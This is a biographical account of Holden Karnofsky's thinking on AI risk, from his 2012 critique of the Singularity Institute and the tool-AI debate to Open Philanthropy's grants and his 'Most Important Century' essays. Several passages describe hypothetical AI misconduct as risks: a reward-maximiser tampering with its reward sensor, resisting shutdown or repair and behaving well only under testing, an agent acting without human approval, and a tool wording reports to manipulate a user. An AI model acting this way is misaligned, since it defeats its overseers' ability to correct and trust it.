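# Holden Karnofsky on AI Risk, from the 2012 Critique of MIRI to Anthropic's Scaling Policy

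## GiveWell and the case against the Singularity Institute, 2007 to 2012

Holden Karnofsky is an American grantmaker and writer whose views on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have influenced charities, foundations and AI companies. He began his career at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. In 2007 he and a colleague there, Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its reasoning about where a donation does the most good. He later co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of OpenAI, and has worked at the AI company Anthropic since January 2025. His position on AI risk changed a great deal over those years. In 2012 he advised donors against giving to the Singularity Institute, the best-known organisation in the field, but within a few years he was directing grants to the field, including to that organisation.

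GiveWell developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some people in the movement, like GiveWell, looked for charities with solid proof of results. Others thought preventing human extinction mattered more than anything else, and they repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute (SI). SI was a small nonprofit associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

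Karnofsky's long critique of May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarised SI's case as a chain of claims. Somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score. Humans will not be able to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, so unless the AGI is designed with great care, it will essentially wipe out humanity. SI called an AGI with suitable goals "Friendly" and wanted a theory of Friendliness to exist before anyone built the first AGI.

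Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not consider SI a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed SI's staff, who put their expenses at around $500,000 a year. He told them he agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he doubted the team because he saw few publications and no patents or commercial products. He suggested that people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to build something benign and useful along the way, such as translation software. The staff answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could work against their mission.

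### Why a tiny chance was not enough

Many of SI's supporters thought such doubts didn't matter. They reasoned that with all of humanity at stake, even a tiny probability of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky argued against this kind of reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

Karnofsky accepted the goal of maximising expected value, which is the sum of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He objected to calculating it from a string of guesses and then ranking charities by the result, as though a rough estimate deserved as much trust as a solid one. For example, somebody might be able to save a drowning child at the cost of a $1,000 suit, but guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. The calculation alone would rank the research higher. Similarly, ranking restaurants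 by average rating alone would put one with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, which is the view a person already holds about how much good such actions tend to do. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. Let the prior be a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Let the new estimate be *x*, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *e*. The adjusted expected value is then the average of *m* and *x*, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

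adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 gets the same weight as the prior, and the adjusted value is 5. If the error is 10, the estimate gets only a hundredth of the prior's weight, and the adjusted value is 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1. So two estimates with the same midpoint can differ about fiftyfold in their value to a donor.

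The extreme case is a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for $10 and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Assuming a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty does not help much, because the stranger can always name a bigger number. In Karnofsky's model, the error grows with the claim. If an action has a claimed value of *X*, but the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, then the error is about *X* and the formula gives *X*/(*X*² + 1).

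| Claimed value *X* | After a flat 99.99% discount | After the Bayesian adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

Past a claimed value of 1, a bigger promise makes the action worth less.

The essay's argument depends heavily on its bell curves. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments at GiveWell that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, but he held that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is correct for the mugger's case. A normal curve practically rules out extreme values before there is any evidence. On the discussion site LessWrong, where Karnofsky also posted the essay, a reader raised the example of asteroid defence, which will almost certainly either do nothing or save everybody. A symmetrical error curve treats it as nearly as likely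 to kill billions as to save them. Yudkowsky objected to the worked example, arguing that if a precise estimate lands ten standard deviations from the prior, one of the two is wrong, and averaging them only hides the problem.

These objections seem strong against the formula as a general answer to small probabilities of huge effects, but weaker against the advice to distrust rough estimates. Karnofsky had written that he trusted his intuitions more than the framework and would probably keep his conclusion if the framework failed.

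SI did not base its case on tiny probabilities. Its staff told Karnofsky in the 2011 interview that others might invoke Pascal's Mugging on their behalf "but we don't". Yudkowsky wrote that people who cannot argue for a medium probability of a large impact should not bother. Both sides therefore accepted that SI needed a real chance of helping, but disagreed about whether it had one.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

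SI's staff had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of their most impressive supporters. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records Karnofsky's call with Tallinn, which Amodei joined, and the emails Karnofsky and Tallinn exchanged until late June. Karnofsky compared SI's work to trying "to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn thought humanity had a double-digit percentage chance of dying in an AGI disaster, and that sitting and waiting was much worse than starting too early.

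Karnofsky developed the idea of "tool AI" in these emails. He asked why a computer able to predict the results of different actions could not simply report them. He offered Google Maps as his model and outlined such a program in a few lines of pseudocode. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, runs through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, and reports the action with the best score. Only the prediction step would have to surpass what people and computers could already do.

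Tallinn doubted that such a program would stay a tool for long. Anybody could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking for the best action and carrying it out, for instance one that asked which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competing teams would want to cut the time their system spent waiting for a human. He also suspected that the prediction step hid all the hard problems. Karnofsky granted that the system would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the danger came from its user. He argued that a greedy or malicious user would ignore research on Friendliness and that a well-meaning user would not need it.

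Karnofsky and Tallinn did not reach agreement, but they narrowed their dispute to one claim with three parts: the first AGI will be a tool of this kind, it will have no side effects, and nobody will use it to build an AGI of another kind. Tallinn put the probability that all three are true below 10%, and probably below 1%. He thought Karnofsky put it at 99% or more. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but perhaps close enough for the time being. They disagreed little about timing. Tallinn estimated at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, which did not sound unreasonable to Karnofsky. Karnofsky expected many revolutionary but specialised AI systems to come first and make SI's theories obsolete.

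### The critique of May 2012

By 2012 GiveWell had opened GiveWell Labs, a programme that could consider any cause, and Karnofsky felt he owed its readers an explanation of why it still would not recommend SI. He published the explanation on LessWrong and took personal responsibility for the arguments, though his colleagues shared the conclusion.

Karnofsky began by supposing that SI had built the AGI it was aiming for, one with a Friendly utility function. He also supposed that SI had a formal argument for the design's safety, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Even then, he thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the AGI on would lead to an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring. The designers might have specified their values wrongly, or specified them correctly without foreseeing the consequences. The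 AGI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that showed only after it had begun to change things. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography, where proofs of security still turn out to be wrong after decades of practice. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that nobody could experiment first in this case.

His next objection was that SI had ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is an example: it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take, ignore or change by adjusting the settings. A tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its likely effects along the way, and which other actions score well. The agent instead executes A. Karnofsky believed that programmers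 could separate the calculation from the second step in nearly all modern software, and so could choose the harmless version of that step. A tool-AGI could then help people work out how to build a safe agent and test proposals as they went.

Karnofsky anticipated several objections. He argued that an AI that rewrites its own code could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool, and that a tool that lacked data could recommend collecting more. If people racing for power built agents anyway, he thought they would be too reckless to bother with a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. This last answer concedes quite a lot, because a safer design does not remove the danger if reckless people can still build agents. He also did not say what the security measures would be.

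Finally, Karnofsky thought SI's scenario was much too specific. It required a sudden jump to AGI, but specialised programs were already overtaking humans in one domain after another and might transform the world first. He also thought "Friendliness" might come with intelligence, since programmers usually judge a program's intelligence by whether it gives answers they find helpful. He thought it over 90% likely that SI's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

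The estimate of a bad outcome assumes that somebody has already built an all-powerful maximising agent and turned it on, and the estimate of irrelevance is about SI's concepts. Neither estimates the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Together they led him to conclude that SI's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk of extinction. He added that more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was near or whether it would bother to attack humans, would not have been enough by themselves to put him off.

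The rest of the critique dealt with SI as an organisation. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements, and he suspected that two famous supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, disagreed with SI's specific views. SI had set few goals that would show if it was failing. Its supporters seemed to believe in their own superior rationality without achievements to match, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He thought it pointed to a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

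Karnofsky called extinction risk a promising area and advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund for future grants in that area. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply authorised by the Singularity Institute.

### The replies

SI used fewer than 14,000 of them. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, had already conceded part of the case in a note that Karnofsky printed at the top of the critique. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially on past competence, or incorrect but not answered in clear argumentative writing by SI. He put tool AI in the second group. In the comments he listed repairs: a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, several people watching the bank accounts, and court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. He wrote that money had not been the barrier to making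 many of these changes earlier, and blamed "a gap in general rationality".

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) addressed only the technical question. He argued that a machine that advises and a machine that acts would be similar internally. Both would need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and a way to represent what the user wants, so building a safe tool would require nearly the same experts as building a safe agent.

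Yudkowsky then went through the pseudocode. No program can examine every possible action, so it has to take shortcuts, and the plan it returns depends on the search method as well as the goal. Reporting the plan is hard too. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions, and a human could not check a claim that some DNA sequence will cure cancer. One could instruct the program to prefer plans that people understand, but then it is selecting its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky gave an example from a LessWrong reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the report comes true and the disease is gone at no cost, even though nothing in the program was aimed at harm.

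Yudkowsky also denied that SI had been negligent in not discussing tools. He said that leading figures in AI such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of them as the obvious solution, and that plenty of software acts without human approval, from a car's stability control to high-frequency trading. He allowed that a planning machine might turn out to be the best design, but said that judging this was a job for specialists, whom SI existed to employ. In response to Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance of disaster even after 100 experts had checked the design, he asked what Karnofsky knew in advance that all of them would miss, and wrote that human values are complicated but only finitely so.

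In a longer reply in July, Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He also denied that SI's case depended on a sudden jump in capability, because part of a Friendly AI team's job was to find out which research would stay relevant. Karnofsky answered that the more broadly SI described its mission, the more impressive it had to be as an organisation, since donors can check a narrow promise much more easily than a general intention to reduce risk. He also said his worry about Friendly agents did not depend on tools being the solution, because there might be safer approaches that nobody had yet thought of.

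In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky made a more specific proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. He proposed a program that would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, answer questions about its effects and leave people to carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's equation can only score the machine's own sensory input, and that nobody knew how to make it score a fact about the outside world. Answering questions about effects raised a further difficulty. If one of two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, the program will mention this only if it has information that the music matters.

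Karnofsky responded that developers of ordinary software had repeatedly met such problems and solved them with good interfaces. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which each player returns to a favourite comparison and nobody examines the thing itself. He pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, which made its recommendations hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had interfaces for that too. He asked SI for detailed cases of existing software in which the tool approach had failed and proof in advance had been necessary. Yudkowsky offered none, though another reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation code.

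Yudkowsky seems to have won the argument about whether a tool is simple to build, and Karnofsky later retreated from much of his position. But SI had not shown that an AGI must be an agent, which was the assumption Karnofsky had asked it to defend. Karnofsky did not defend the 90% figure when Yudkowsky asked him to, and he did not address the case of the patient, where the report itself does the damage. He also made little further progress on the master program that Tallinn had described a year earlier. He thought sensible people would decline to attach one, and for everyone else he proposed only unspecified security measures.

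## The change of mind and the grants on AI risk, 2013 to 2021

Karnofsky and his colleagues announced GiveWell Labs in September 2011. Their partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, meaning that extra money could achieve something. Their early choices were unrelated to AI. In GiveWell's *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, for example, they announced $3 million for criminal justice reform. In August 2014 they renamed the programme the Open Philanthropy Project, which separated from GiveWell in 2017. Karnofsky told an Open Philanthropy research event in June 2017 that they had spent the first few years choosing areas, and that 2016 was the first year of large-scale giving, at over $100 million.

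### Why the experts were silent

In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the shortage of expert support for the Singularity Institute (SI, later MIRI) as evidence against its ideas. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains his reasoning and why he gave it up. He had assumed that every important topic has a community of qualified experts, so he thought that if the relevant computer scientists did not endorse SI, they probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to engage. His best guess was that these counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents, partly because friends in technical fields found that distinction intuitive.

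In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He got the sense from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in SI's topics, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. GiveWell Labs began a short investigation in January 2014 and interviewed several senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. By June Karnofsky guessed that researchers had no good reasons for ignoring the problem.

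The biggest change came with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines might quickly become far more intelligent than humans and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release. He thought its message was very similar to SI's, though clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving machines objectives that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues were unlikely to have had rebuttals ready.

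In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy sent representatives, whose reports convinced Karnofsky that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. Many researchers then signed an open letter, which he considered too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of the investigation, still treated the letter as grounds for concern. If the signatories thought that loss of control over AI deserved research, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they did not, their signing without a disclaimer suggested that qualified people had not examined the question, which was also concerning. The letter is weak evidence because it supports the same conclusion on either reading. The lack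 of good rebuttals is stronger evidence, because critics had plenty of opportunity to offer them in the months after Bostrom's book came out.

Technical developments also weakened the case for tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, was producing impressive systems whose inner workings people could not easily read. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, so it produces agents. The tool Karnofsky described in 2012 had to show users how it had scored the alternatives, and he now thought such transparency might be extremely hard to achieve. He also thought an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but his view was now much closer to Yudkowsky's 2012 reply.

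Karnofsky had also believed that people rarely do much good without "feedback loops", in which they try something, see the result and adjust. He became less strict about this after reading history. His colleagues scanned 100 claimed successes in philanthropy and found more impressive cases than he had expected, many with little feedback along the way. He was also struck by how often the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple premises to positions that later generations accepted, such as equal rights for women. Effective altruists now looked to him like people who had seen something important early. He acknowledged that his social circle had changed too, and that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague from Bostrom's institute, but he considered this a relatively minor influence.

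By early 2015 Karnofsky regarded value alignment as a real risk. He no longer took experts' silence as evidence against it, because he had concluded that no established field had expertise in the subject and that nobody he knew of had thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He also no longer expected that building AI as a tool would remove the danger, and he acknowledged that MIRI was better run than before.

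He kept his view that feedback is valuable and that much of the effective altruism community underrates it. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea only because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw, and he defended donors who preferred GiveWell's charities to speculative work. He did not revisit his 2012 prediction that SI's concept of Friendliness would come to seem unimportant, though that prediction is hard to reconcile with his new position.

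Karnofsky thought he had needed new evidence to change his mind, and did not think he had been stubborn or illogical. Much of that evidence was other people's reactions to an argument that had changed little since SI first made it.

### The case for AI as a priority

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which a system could meet in any of three ways:

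- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, without their help, to develop a technology that drives such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, in 2016, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The definition does not require consciousness or the full range of human abilities. An AI that greatly accelerated a few important sciences could qualify even if it were poor at much else.

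Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. In the survey he considered most useful, the median answer from leading researchers was a 10% chance that machines could carry out most human professions by 2024, but he gave the survey little weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, in which they went through recent progress and tried to list the remaining technical obstacles. He described the three as close friends and acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample. He also wrote that he could not share everything behind his view, so readers could do little to check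 the figure until Open Philanthropy published its research on timelines some years later.

Karnofsky then made the case for giving in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Authoritarians or terrorists could misuse it, or a highly capable system could pursue a badly specified goal. As an example of the second, he described a system that learns to maximise a reward signal. If it became capable enough, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being shut down or repaired. It might behave well in every test and discover this strategy only after release, when it had more data about the world.

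His rough impression was that catastrophic accidents did not have "a high overall likelihood", because he expected people to take measures against them. He thought such accidents could still be very important because of the stakes, and said that he might change his mind within a year or so.

On neglectedness, he found that only a few organisations were working to reduce the risk, most of them connected to effective altruism and with little overlap with mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be irrelevant. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that argument, and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that there were useful problems to work on. He also thought that even if the projects failed, grants could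 increase the number of people with technical backgrounds thinking about the risk.

Karnofsky also worried about doing harm. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and that exaggerated media stories could lead to it. To test the plan, he and his colleagues asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical had declined to talk.

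### The reasoning behind the bet

In an essay for Open Philanthropy in April 2016, Karnofsky called his approach "hits-based giving". He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both would prevent 500 deaths on average, and he regarded them as equally good. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, because a few enormous successes could make up for all the failures. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields. He argued that a funder looking for such successes should not insist on strong evidence or follow expert opinion.

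This seems to contradict, but only partly, his 2011 warning against rough estimates of expected value. He was warning then about guesswork involving huge effects, and a 10% chance is not tiny. But a funder who asks for less evidence is more exposed to the error he had described, in which the most exciting estimate is also the most mistaken. He guarded against this by studying a field deeply, or finding trustworthy people who had, and by not relying entirely on one argument.

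He had developed that last idea in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess at each step of a single argument and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking, also described in the EA Forum's *Sequence vs. cluster thinking*, means considering a question from several perspectives and giving less weight to the conclusions of the more uncertain ones. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another then gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times better. Applied to AI, this lets the enormous stakes count in favour of the cause without settling the question by themselves.

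In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to Open Philanthropy's whole budget. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

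His main argument was about diminishing returns. Suppose the best of ten worldviews does five times as much good as any of the others with the same money, but giving it ten times as much money only doubles the good it does. If a tenth of the budget does *X* good in an ordinary worldview, spending the whole budget on the best one does 2 × 5*X* = 10*X*, while splitting it equally among all ten does 9*X* + 5*X* = 14*X*. He also argued that people with different values would agree to split the money this way if they did not know in advance which of them would end up with it.

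Karnofsky noted that the calculation fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. Some effective altruists believe this about protecting the long-term future, even allowing for a 99% chance that their arguments are misguided. He had no formal answer to them and relied instead on something like cluster thinking to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022), he warned that effective altruists who pursue a single goal without limits could do serious harm. He became more worried about this two months later, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the prominent effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried.

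### The grants

Open Philanthropy first funded work on AI risk in 2015. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's research competition, which Elon Musk had mostly financed, so that the institute could fund all the proposals its reviewers had judged strongest.

A year later, in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI, the organisation Karnofsky had criticised in 2012, after an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent results from its "Agent Foundations" programme, highly theoretical research on how an ideal reasoner should work. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though the academics did not see the fifth, which MIRI had not yet written up. Daniel Dewey, who managed the AI grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

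The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had made AI urgent for Karnofsky. MIRI had predicted that even if it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for.

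Open Philanthropy therefore decided against $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI grow as fast as it could. It still gave a smaller sum because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted a variety of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's "logical induction" result by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The views of most of its advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, so the increase depended heavily on one person's endorsement.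 Good Ventures records a further $2,652,500 over two years.

Open Philanthropy also funded technical research closer to the mainstream. In August 2016 it granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, hoping that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and an easier career to choose. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246.

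The most controversial grant was to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance with one other director (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader partnership in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems.

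Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI, the grant recipient, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers, including these two, when it judged OpenAI one of the two most suitable laboratories, although it also consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in 2017. She later worked at OpenAI, then helped found a rival company, Anthropic, with her brother. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest.

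Open Philanthropy's largest grants in this area went to CSET, a policy centre in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the first grant, $55 million over five years, which it made in January 2019 to launch the centre. CSET's director was Jason Matheny, who had led the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents, and that they needed good advice before demands for government action grew. It acknowledged that the centre might prompt premature regulation. Grants of $8 million and $38.92 million in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million.

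The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began in Oxford, received much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $450,000 in May 2020, mainly to bring in visiting researchers, and another $2,537,600 over two years in December 2021, for research and for training people to enter the field.

### Criticism of the funder

Critics of the OpenAI grant argued that it gave money and respectability to a company whose research intensified competition between laboratories. Defenders replied that the grant did not create OpenAI, whose backers had already pledged $1 billion, so $30 million could not have made much difference to its pace. This answers the objection about money well, but it is weaker on respectability, which does not depend on the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy had also justified the grant by the influence it would bring, and there is little public evidence of what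 that influence achieved. Karnofsky later described his seat on OpenAI's board as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early stage, and supporters credit him with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had moved to CSET, joined the board in 2021. She was one of the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned a few days later.

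Other critics thought one foundation had too much power over a small field. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms and toward speculative disasters, and that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would benefit the leading AI companies.

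Open Philanthropy had repeatedly warned that its own grants could lead to premature regulation, so its earlier record does not suggest a plan to bring regulation in. It had also funded MIRI's unusual approach partly to keep the field diverse. But the concern about grantees' dependence on it remains. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget, but admitted that its other AI grantees relied on it more than OpenAI did. That year it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's costs.

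Critics also complained that Karnofsky had become less open. He had made GiveWell transparent partly to get criticism from many directions. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, in February 2017, he wrote that he had come to see fewer benefits and greater drawbacks in public debate, and that the most useful criticism usually came privately from well-informed people. He had already argued in his essay on hits-based giving that staff might avoid a good grant if they had to justify it fully in writing, so other people now wrote the public explanations after the decision.

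In August 2017 Open Philanthropy also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. Its policy was still to disclose them to its decision-makers. That may protect decisions from bias, but outsiders can't check whether it does. Open Philanthropy had published the OpenAI disclosures five months earlier, and under the new practice readers would not have learned about the shared house or the engagement.

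## The Most Important Century and the argument that AI could take over, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes, explaining why he thought AI mattered so much. He also collected the posts as *The Most Important Century* (2021). In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said that he and his colleagues were making very big decisions based on this belief about AI. He also hoped that critics would change his mind if he was wrong.

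Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that humans would stop being the main force in world events this century. Whatever replaced them might then build galaxy-wide civilisations that stayed stable for billions of years. If so, people alive now would have the last chance to influence how the change goes. He did not claim to know whether the result would be good.

### From a strange era to explosive growth

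Karnofsky had doubted such claims for years because it seemed unlikely that he would be living at such a special moment. In the opening post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argued that the alternatives are strange too. If humanity took 100,000 years to spread through the galaxy instead of a century or two, the difference would be too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and people today would still be among the first of an enormous number. A sceptic who denies that this will ever happen must believe that settling space is practically impossible, that nobody will do it, or that humanity will die out and leave no intelligent machines behind. This is a good answer to plain incredulity, but it shows only that our era is special, not that this century is. Karnofsky granted that the slower view is less urgent for people alive now.

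In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he turned to the present and considered what would happen if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year. It would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years, or about 234 doublings, it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he reported that some readers thought creativity could keep improving life without using more and more material. Karnofsky had allowed for this possibility, but he thought it would require a transformation far greater than any in history.

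He therefore expected stagnation, collapse, or an explosion in which growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits. An economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20. His colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to the past acceleration and extended it forward, which gave infinite growth this century. Karnofsky took this to mean the fastest growth possible before the limits. The arithmetic about atoms shows only that 2% growth is temporary. Growth could continue for thousands of years and then fade, so he still needed a reason to expect a break within decades.

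His reason was that technology might greatly increase the number of minds. In *The Duplicator* he imagined a machine that copies people. More people would have more ideas, the ideas would raise output, and the output would support more people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) he replaced the machine with computer simulations of particular people, and he thought these were almost certainly feasible. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of themselves to try different solutions to a problem, and run them much faster than a human brain. Whoever controlled the server could also program the simulated world to return to an earlier state whenever a ruler was about to lose power. Karnofsky called such permanence "lock-in" and found it disturbing, though he thought it could also protect human rights permanently.

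Karnofsky brought AI into the argument in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He coined the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many, and it could be worse than humans at everything else. The concept is a more specific version of the "transformative AI" in his 2016 posts. Such systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more, so innovation would no longer depend on human population growth. They might also quickly invent digital people.

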